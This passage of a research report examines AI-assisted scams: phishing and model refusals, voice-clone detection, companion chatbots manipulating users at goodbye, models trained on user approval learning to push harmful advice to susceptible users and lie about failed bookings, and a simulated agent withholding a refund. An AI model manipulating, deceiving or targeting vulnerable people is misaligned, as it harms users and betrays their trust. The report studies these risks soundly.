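| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% |

These numbers are too small to rank the models. Even if DeepSeek's emails had a true click rate of nearly 9%, the same as Meta's result here, 40 of them could plausibly produce no clicks. The emails also used different stories, so Meta's higher rate may partly reflect the appeal of free coffee.

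The 11% figure shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click. The study can't show whether AI makes phishing more effective, because nobody received a human-written email, or whether older people are easier to fool, because it had no younger group. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days. Heiding and Lermen think this made them more cautious, so the result understates the danger. But some may have clicked because they thought the email was part of the study.

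### Whether models refuse to write scams

Heiding and Lermen also sent six of the leading models in 2025 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests were openly criminal, while others disguised their purpose or didn't state it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least willing to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each complied with at least seven out of ten requests in at least one of the four categories of request.

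Another language model classified each reply as help or not, and some of its classifications are debatable. A quarter of the requests did not mention a crime, and a novelist or a fraud-awareness trainer might have wanted the same text. This problem also arose in the 2024 spear-phishing study. Most models refused requests that openly described phishing, but the refusals were easy to get round because a good phishing email can be identical to a legitimate one. The models never refused to research the targets.

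All six models in the refusal test are now more than a year old, and Anthropic's romance-scam tests and those in *Cheap Date?* suggest that newer models are stricter. But those tests used conversations, which give a model much more evidence of fraud than a single email does. Stricter commercial models also don't stop criminals from running open-weight models on their own computers, as Czybik and colleagues did in their research.

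### How a short recording becomes new speech

To build a voice-cloning system, developers train a neural network on thousands of hours of speech from many people. *When voices can be cloned* gives the example of NaturalSpeech 2, which was trained on 44,000 hours. The network learns how words sound in general and how one voice differs from another.

To clone a voice, a user supplies a recording of it, and the software extracts the characteristics that distinguish it. The user then types any text, and the system generates speech in that voice. Because the network has already learned the general patterns of speech, it needs only a small sample of the new voice. A few seconds can be enough, according to AIP's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026). A related technique, voice conversion, changes the sound of a person's voice but keeps their words, so the user can speak instead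 of typing.

Voice cloning was already cheap in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. A magician made the recording for $150 with a service that charged as little as $5 a month, according to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025).

### Whether listeners can tell

A scammer's voice clone has to sound like a particular person and sound human. Barrington and colleagues tested both, using clones of 220 people's voices made with the same company's software.

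In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't mention AI. The typical listener matched a clone to the real person 83% of the time. For comparison, the typical listener matched two real recordings of one person every time and mistook two people with similar voices for each other 11% of the time.

In the second test, another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They mistook 39% of the clones for real people and 33% of the real voices for AI. At that rate, someone who hung up whenever a voice seemed artificial would often hang up on a real relative.

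A newer and larger study, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners matched a clone to the real person in 59% of their answers, not far below the 69% for two real recordings of the same person. They mistook different people for the same person in 26%. The task was harder because the real recordings came from different interviews. When both clips came from a single recording, the share of correct matches rose to 91%.

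The two studies' results are closer when the clones' scores are compared with the scores for real voices. On a scale where 0% means listeners match a clone no more often than they match a different person, and 100% means they match it as often as a second real recording, the clones would score about 81% in the first study and about 77% in the second. The lower figure in the newer study therefore doesn't show that clones have become less convincing, especially as the two teams used different cloning software.

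Listeners may find it even harder to judge whether a voice is real when the clips are short and clean. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single sentences with breaths and background noise removed. Listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human in one experiment, and 70% and 72% in another. They more easily recognised artificial voices that did not copy anyone, labelling only about 40% of them as human.

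Listeners seem to be more accurate when speech is longer and more spontaneous. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, typical accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the openings of scam calls, with hesitations such as "um" written into the scripts. Their 22 participants classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, worse than guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. However, all 16 clips came from two artificial voices and two human speakers, so one person who sounded stiff reading a script could have lowered the score considerably. In *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, a study of 54 Spanish and Japanese speakers, average accuracy was 59%.

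Practice may not easily make people better at recognising fake voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but did not make their judgements more accurate. Software that detects fake audio can do better than people in some tests, but it is harder to use during a live call.

Studies conflict on whether age affects people's ability to recognise AI speech. Barrington and colleagues found no effect among listeners aged 18 to 77, but the average age was 35, so the study included few older people. In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, middle-aged and older adults were worse than younger ones at recognising AI speech, and poorer hearing did not explain the difference. People who were good at hearing emotion in tone of voice were also better at spotting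 AI. The AI speech in that study did not imitate particular people, so it is unclear whether older listeners would have the same difficulty with clones of their relatives.

Most listeners in these experiments were also judging strangers, or public figures they did not recognise, but a parent knows a child's voice far better. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, tested clones of familiar voices on 17 students who knew the cloned lecturer and 65 followers of two social media creators. The followers often recognised the creator but noticed differences from the real voice. However, the voices came from animated characters with stiff faces, which would have made the clones seem more artificial than a voice on the telephone. The researchers also cite a telephone-scam experiment by Sharevski and colleagues (2025)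 as evidence that familiar cloned voices can still persuade people in emotional situations despite technical flaws.

### What a mother's recognition can prove

Deborah Del Mastro, the mother who paid a ransom for a daughter who had not been kidnapped, told the Senate committee in July 2026 that her ordeal lasted five and a half hours. *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* presents it as fact that the voice she heard was cloned, but its only evidence is that she recognised the voice.

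The listening experiments show why recognising a voice does not prove who is speaking. Listeners mistook different people for the same person in 11% to 26% of comparisons, even though the speakers were calm and the listeners had nothing else to focus on. Del Mastro knew her daughter's voice much better than those listeners knew the speakers, but crying changes how a person sounds, and she had been led to expect her daughter. In *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers*, people were biased towards hearing two women, or two young people, as one speaker. Barrington and colleagues found the opposite for women, so this bias may depend on the test.

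Del Mastro could have heard a cloned voice or another woman sobbing on a poor line. A recording of the call might settle the question, as might evidence that the callers had used a cloning service. The answer matters to anyone using cases like hers to measure how much fraud depends on AI.

### Fake faces on video calls

Workers in scam compounds use face-swapping software on video calls. The software tracks the worker's face on camera and replaces it with another person's in each frame, fast enough for a live conversation.

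The experiments that Barrington and colleagues review used photographs and recorded videos. People did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs. For videos of people talking, some studies found accuracy only slightly above chance, while a large study of fabricated political speeches found accuracy of at least 80%. In that study, people did better with sound and picture together than with sound alone. They also knew most of the speakers well, which may have helped.

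These results apply only partly to live calls. The software can't go back and correct a bad frame, and the other person can ask the caller to do something unexpected. But a scammer can keep the call short and blame a poor connection for any blurring. The theft from Arup shows that a fake video call can work, but not how often, because failed attempts rarely make the news.

### From a mistake to a loss

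The email experiments ended when someone clicked on a link. To lose money, that person would usually also have to enter a password or make a payment, and the bank would have to let the transaction through. One of the 12 people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired doctor of 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

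Losses are probably much rarer than clicks. At the German university, 330 of the 3,177 people who received an AI-personalised email clicked on it. If 2.35% of clicks led to a payment, as the 2024 spear-phishing study assumed, about eight of those people would have lost money. The true rate could be very different, and it may vary with the type of email. By Herley's reasoning, a more believable message attracts more people who become suspicious later, so doubling the clicks may not double the losses. An employer has more reason to worry about the clicks themselves, because one stolen password can let criminals into its network.

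The listening tests could overstate or understate how well people detect cloned voices in real calls. Participants concentrated on the voice because that was the task, whereas a frightened parent is thinking about the child and may never consider whether the voice is real. But a parent can also hang up and ring the child, which participants could not do. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions, since longer, unscripted speech was easier to judge, but the man who called Del Mastro had forbidden her to speak.

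Recognising that something is wrong may not protect people either. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues on telephone scams in which people often went along with the caller even while expressing suspicion.

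## Chatbots and agents that manipulate people without a scammer's instructions

Users of companion chatbots can end up continuing a conversation they have tried to leave, much as people stay on the line with a caller they suspect of a scam. The pressure on chatbot users comes from a product they chose to install.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a friend. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users in its data did so, and that on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that a user is about to leave, and a company that earns more from longer sessions has a reason to use that signal to try to keep them talking.

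De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then send a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app. Two people then sorted the replies. The abstract mentions 1,200 "real farewells", but the users were simulated.

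The researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

News articles give different overall figures. The figure in the latest version of the paper is 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used such tactics. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. "Nearly 40%" is 37.4% rounded up, and the 43% in some articles appears to come from an earlier draft.

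To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with a manipulative line copied from the apps, such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

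| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claims to be hurt or needy | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
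| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

The researchers' main finding is that manipulative replies raised engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. Average engagement after the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") was nearly 16 times that after a neutral reply, so the 14 probably counts only the increase. Both numbers are large because hardly anyone who got a neutral reply wrote back. The hint kept people for about 98 seconds, compared with 16 for a neutral reply.

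In much of this extra conversation, people were trying to leave again. Among 250 participants who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were going. Many were polite, and one said they would be back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were annoyed, especially when Jessie pretended to grab them by the arm.

Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, presumably because people wrote a sharp reply and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. The result for guilt may not hold outside the laboratory, because few people feel they owe anything to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago, but someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might.

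The hint was the most effective tactic and the one people minded least. Clinging and physical restraint made readers much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. A company that tests different replies and tracks how many users leave would therefore have little reason to stop using it. Recognising the manipulation may give people some defence. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, an announcement of a 2026 talk by De Freitas, curiosity had less effect on people who perceived an intent to manipulate them.

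Flourish, a wellness app, had a clean record, which shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to the apps' aims, since Flourish is meant to support mental health and the others to retain users. That is plausible, but a single app can't establish it, and the rates among the other five varied more than fourfold. Some of this variation may come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of those, so a possessive reply may be part of a melodramatic role that someone wrote for fun.

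Long relationships can involve stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports on diaries and interviews from 16 young adults with AI romantic partners. Some companions claimed to need care, begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the participants' relationships were real, unlike the one with Jessie.

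The apps also pressure users outside the conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluated companion apps and found that every one delayed or obscured information about which features cost money, and had default settings that made users lose time, money or privacy. Someone at the company chose those settings, but the source of a chatbot's pleading is harder to identify because developers can produce it without writing any manipulative lines.

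### How training for approval can teach manipulation

The ratings that developers use to train a model usually come from paid reviewers, but they can also be a thumbs up or down from users, which is free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from user ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more replies like those that got approval and fewer like those that got disapproval, then repeated the process with the updated model.

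In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and approved when it encouraged them to give in. The original model almost never encouraged them, but it learned to within a few rounds of training.

Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the researchers next had only a small minority do so. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave the others backgrounds suggesting independence. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

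Training a model on user approval can teach it to give harmful advice only to susceptible users. Suppose these users account for 2% of conversations and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that always gives good advice gets approval in 98% of conversations, and one that always gives harmful advice gets it in 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and adjusts its advice gets approval every time, so training favours that behaviour even if nobody intends it. The model doesn't need an explicit label identifying gullible users, since the researchers got similar results when the groups differed in other ways.

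Managers in scam compounds similarly teach their workers to look for lonely and trusting targets. In the experiment, however, the model gained only approval, and the harm to the user was a by-product.

Targeted manipulation is hard to detect by testing. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, probably because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies. Adding conventional safety examples to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harm. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

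The researchers also had the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified encouraging the user by citing the user's well-being. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model arrives at an answer, but this result suggests that a company could read the reasoning and still miss the problem.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show that a model can learn through training to find susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real people would reward such replies. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten, so the experiments provide little evidence about manipulation that builds up over months.

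In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used model GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, but the episode confirmed that training on real users' approval can change a model's behavior in ways its developer doesn't want.

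Users can also reward flattery without noticing how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who got flattering advice were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards, possibly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Yet they rated the replies more highly, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again, so a company that measured only satisfaction would count the flattery as a success.

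### Attachment that outlasts enjoyment

Researchers have run trials lasting several weeks to test whether people come to rely on a warm chatbot, which single conversations can't show. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT.

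To vary the model's warmth in steps, the researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted set amounts of it. The model joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings at one end of the scale, and was cold and formal at the other.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version felt on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined, by a similar margin, to seek AI companionship in future.

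Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming steadily more relationship-seeking, though the typical 2025 model was still a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Over time, 23% of participants reported more sadness at parting but less enjoyment, which the researchers describe as a sign of growing dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11.

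Calling two trends in a questionnaire "dependency" overstates them. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and sadness at losing a daily routine isn't an illness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 12-study review that concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence doesn't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction.

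An earlier trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI measured dependence more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The measure of emotional dependence covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Participants who used ChatGPT longest each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

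The trial did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so it can't show that longer use caused these outcomes. People may instead have used it more because they were lonely. The average participant also spent only about five minutes a day on it, so there were few heavy users to study.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different chatbot styles. Participants spent the most time with an emotionally expressive voice, but at equal levels of use they were less dependent on it than others were on plain text. More engaging designs do not always make people more dependent, and time spent is a poor measure of dependence.

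### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best argument for companion chatbots is that they can ease loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, mainly because people felt heard. For someone with nobody to call at three in the morning, that may be more company than they could otherwise get. De Freitas led both these experiments and the farewell study, which documented the pressure these products put on users.

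The comfort seems harder to sustain. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen student, some chatted with a supportive AI companion, and others wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely. The review points out that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison slightly favoured the humans. The meetings don't explain why the chatbot did no better than the journal, and a lack of memory would explain it only if memory matters a great deal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had little effect on most outcomes.

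That trial helps to reconcile the findings. Warm versions of the AI improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month, and warmth made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those assigned to discuss politics. The difference was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, and may only mean that the political conversations did people some good.

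Longer studies of ordinary users find that loneliness and chatbot use go together, but are less informative about which causes which. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), an article on a wellness app's website, summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which loneliness and chatbot use each predicted an increase in the other. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes another study, in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The article treats confiding in a chatbot as the cause, but low well-being could also lead people to confide in chatbots, since unhappy people have more to confide and those without friends have fewer alternatives.

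In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. They used software to block more than 30 assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the AI.

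These participants mainly used ChatGPT for work and information. An assistant can leave people a little lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked somebody else, so neither warmth nor manipulation is needed to explain the result. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings.

Chatbots built for a health purpose have a better record. The review cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without it. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, finds stronger evidence for structured therapeutic chatbots than for general companions. It treats dependence and the replacement of human contact as documented harms in some groups, but finds no reliable estimate of how much harm companions cause across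 the population. Averages from trials of mostly healthy adults can't rule out severe harm to a few people, the kind of harm suggested by Williams and colleagues' simulation.

### Two deaths

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had cognitive difficulties after a stroke. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. He fell on his way to the train and died of his injuries three days later.

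Reuters reported the case that August, after reviewing messages his family had provided. The messages show that the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real person, invited him to visit and gave him an address. The chat included a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but this evidently did not outweigh the chatbot's assurances. Nobody stood to gain from his journey, and there is no evidence that anyone at Meta told the chatbot to invite him.

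Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not, and did not claim to be, Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had helped launch an earlier version of the persona. Reuters also obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were authentic and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

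Much less is settled about the other case. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.ai. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the product had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, that a chatbot had presented itself as a licensed therapist, and that the companies were responsible for his death.

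Character.ai expressed sorrow and pointed to new safety features. Its lawyers argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. By then, Character.ai had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

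Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a transcript can show what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Wongbandue's case is clearer in one respect, because he had no apparent reason to make the trip other than the chatbot's invitation. Neither case shows how often chatbots mislead vulnerable people, since these conversations usually become public only after a disaster.

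### Agents that deceive customers

Neither the man nor the boy lost money to fraud. But a company's AI sales or service agent could learn to deceive customers in much the same way as the therapy chatbot learned to encourage harm.

Williams and colleagues tested an assistant that booked tickets for simulated customers. The booking software returned an error that the customers couldn't see. Customers tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the problem, and after training on those ratings it often told them the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often discouraged customers from making them, which would be harder to detect.

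An agent can also deceive customers without this kind of training if deception helps it achieve its goal. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, described how Claude Opus 4.6 had run a simulated vending machine business. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it because every dollar counted. Nobody had told it to lie, although the instruction to do "whatever it takes" was unusually broad. By contrast, the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment hid its promotion of sponsored books because the researchers had told it to.

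All the customers in the booking and vending tests were simulated. In the best-known case involving a real customer's money, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's website chatbot in 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

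Moffatt lost money because he believed a commercial chatbot, but the tribunal found negligence, and nothing suggests that the software had learned to mislead customers for profit. There seems to be no well-documented case of a real person losing money because an AI agent lied, without instructions, to make a sale or avoid a refund. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because the customer sees one wrong answer, which looks like an ordinary mistake, and only the company has the records that could show whether its agent tends to make mistakes that earn the company money.

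## Which people are more vulnerable, and why

Young adults in the US are more likely than older adults to say they have lost money to online scams or attacks, though Americans more often see older people as likely victims. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 adults. In the survey, 26% of adults under 30 said they had lost money this way at some point, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over. However, 84% of respondents thought people aged 65 and over were very or extremely likely to fall victim, while 22% thought so of people aged 30 and under.

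The survey also covered hacked accounts and fraudulent card charges, which can cost people money without deceiving them, so these answers don't show that young people are easier to fool. A fair comparison of age groups has to separate being targeted, responding, losing money, losing a large sum and reporting the scam.

### Whether older people are easier to fool

Targeting is hard to measure because people can only report the attempts they notice, but scammers clearly aim some frauds at older people. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) describes impostors who send retirees fake security alerts to steal their life savings.

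*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* tested 182 adults aged 18 to 90 by sending them simulated phishing emails. The participants had joined a study of how well they "understand themselves and others" and did not expect the emails. Older participants were more susceptible, particularly those with weaker memory and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Dividing 182 people by age, memory and genes leaves small groups, so the result for age alone is more reliable.

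Surveys of victims do not show the same pattern. Gallup (2026) questioned more than 5,100 American adults, and 6% said they had fallen for a financial scam in 2025, with no difference by age. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025), using a different survey, puts the share at 33% for the previous year, with similar rates across age groups. The gap must come mainly from what each survey counts as a scam, but neither result supports the stereotype that older people are the most likely victims. *Extended editorial* (Button, Karagiannopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that middle-aged people have been the most likely victims in England and Wales. However, the rate among people over 65 kept rising up to 2023, while other groups' rates were fairly stable outside the pandemic.

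Older people could be more likely than younger people to respond to a given scam message but lose money no more often, if fewer messages reach them. Button and colleagues point out that many older people do not shop, bank or date online. That protection will shrink as more of them start doing these things.

Older people who lose money to fraud lose more on average. In 2022, victims aged 75 and over who reported to Action Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting service, lost an average of £13,112, over six times the £2,052 lost by victims aged 18 to 24. But older people also have far more wealth, an average of £271,800 among those aged 75 and over compared with £15,100 among those aged 16 to 24. The average loss therefore equalled about 5% of average wealth for the older group and 14% for the younger. Victims may be richer or poorer than other people their age, but a larger loss does not by itself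 show greater gullibility.

Reporting also varies with age. Older Americans file more complaints about scams that cost them nothing, which can make them look more vulnerable than they are.

### A mock scam by telephone

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) staged a scam to see how older people would respond. They invented an agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 people around Chicago from a long-running study of ageing. The average age was 86, and 13% had dementia. Letters and emails warned of a possible breach of their benefits account, and a caller tried twice to reach each person by phone. The participants did not know it was a test.

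The researchers spoke to 203 people, including 17 who called the number themselves. Of the 203, 97 raised doubts and shared no information, while 106 (16.4% of the full group) cooperated or raised no doubts. About 12% of the full group gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The caller used no pressure and named an agency that doesn't exist, so a real scammer might have persuaded more people to cooperate. But some of the 106 only listened politely, so 16.4% is not an estimate of how many would have lost money.

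Among people who talked to the caller, those with dementia were more likely to go along with the call. Of the 19 with dementia, 15 did (79%), compared with 91 of the other 184 (49%). Dementia seems to make little difference in the published comparison, where about 14% of the 106 people who went along had it, as did 14% of the people the researchers never spoke to. That comparison doesn't account for the fact that people with dementia came to the phone less often, which protected them from the scam. However, the numbers are small, and most of the people who went along did not have dementia.

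The groups hardly differed in age, loneliness, trust in others or symptoms of depression, but they differed more in knowledge. The people who went along with the call scored 73% on a test of financial literacy, compared with 80% for the sceptics, and were less aware of scams. Some of the five statements in the awareness questionnaire are about answering calls from unknown callers and staying on the line, so it measures telephone habits as well as knowledge. It may be worse at predicting how someone would respond to a stranger on a dating app.

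### Scam awareness and later dementia

In 2019, Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago, where Yu works, reported on a study of Alzheimer's disease that used the same questionnaire. It followed 935 older people who had no dementia at the start, and about 16% developed Alzheimer's dementia over roughly six years (Physician's Weekly, 2019). *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (Ji and Shroff, 2019) reports that each one-point increase on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean lower awareness, was associated with a 56% higher rate of dementia. Low awareness was also associated with more physical signs of the disease in the brain at autopsy.

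A later study, *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* (Boyle, Wang and colleagues, 2025), followed 1,092 people for an average of five years, during which 188 developed Alzheimer's dementia. The estimated average age of onset was 90.9 for people highly susceptible to scams and 98.2 for people with low susceptibility. Most participants did not develop dementia during the study, so these averages come from a statistical model, and the gap of about seven years has an uncertainty range of about three to eleven years. The link remained among the 770 people with no sign of cognitive impairment at the start.

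These cohort studies follow a group of people over time, so they can show what came first, but that doesn't establish cause. Low awareness came before the diagnosis, but the disease could still have caused it, because Alzheimer's changes the brain years before a doctor can diagnose dementia. Boyle and colleagues favour this explanation. They think early damage weakens people's judgement of others' intentions before ordinary tests of memory and thinking reveal a problem. Poor general health might also contribute to both low awareness and dementia.

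The questionnaire covers habits and beliefs, and someone who scores badly may never have lost any money, so the results do not suggest that falling for a scam leads to dementia. The mock scam and the two dementia studies are not independent confirmations of one another, because all three drew on the same group of mostly white, well-educated people.

*Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* reports that people without dementia were more susceptible to scams if their thinking had declined faster beforehand. That order of events is consistent with the word "consequence" in the title, but this kind of evidence can't establish that the decline caused the susceptibility.

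Vulnerability to scams may not rise steadily as cognition declines. In *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) compared 50 people with cognitive decline and 51 without. Among those with decline, people who did better on cognitive tests were more vulnerable. In *Practical judgment in aging*, people who had noticed a decline in themselves that did not amount to a diagnosis scored worst for scam susceptibility, though the difference could have been due to chance. One possible reason is that people in early decline still manage their own money, whereas someone else usually does this for people with severe dementia.

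*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied reported fraud instead of susceptibility, using a national survey that follows Americans from their fifties onwards. In 2018, 304 people answered six questions about how they felt about their finances. By 2022, 12.5% of the most vulnerable third had experienced fraud, compared with 1.9% of the least vulnerable third. Age, education and income did not predict fraud. However, only 19 people reported fraud, and seven of them were outside the most vulnerable third. A bank that used these questions to choose which customers to give extra protection would miss many victims, and most of the customers it flagged would not become victims.

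### Loneliness and bereavement

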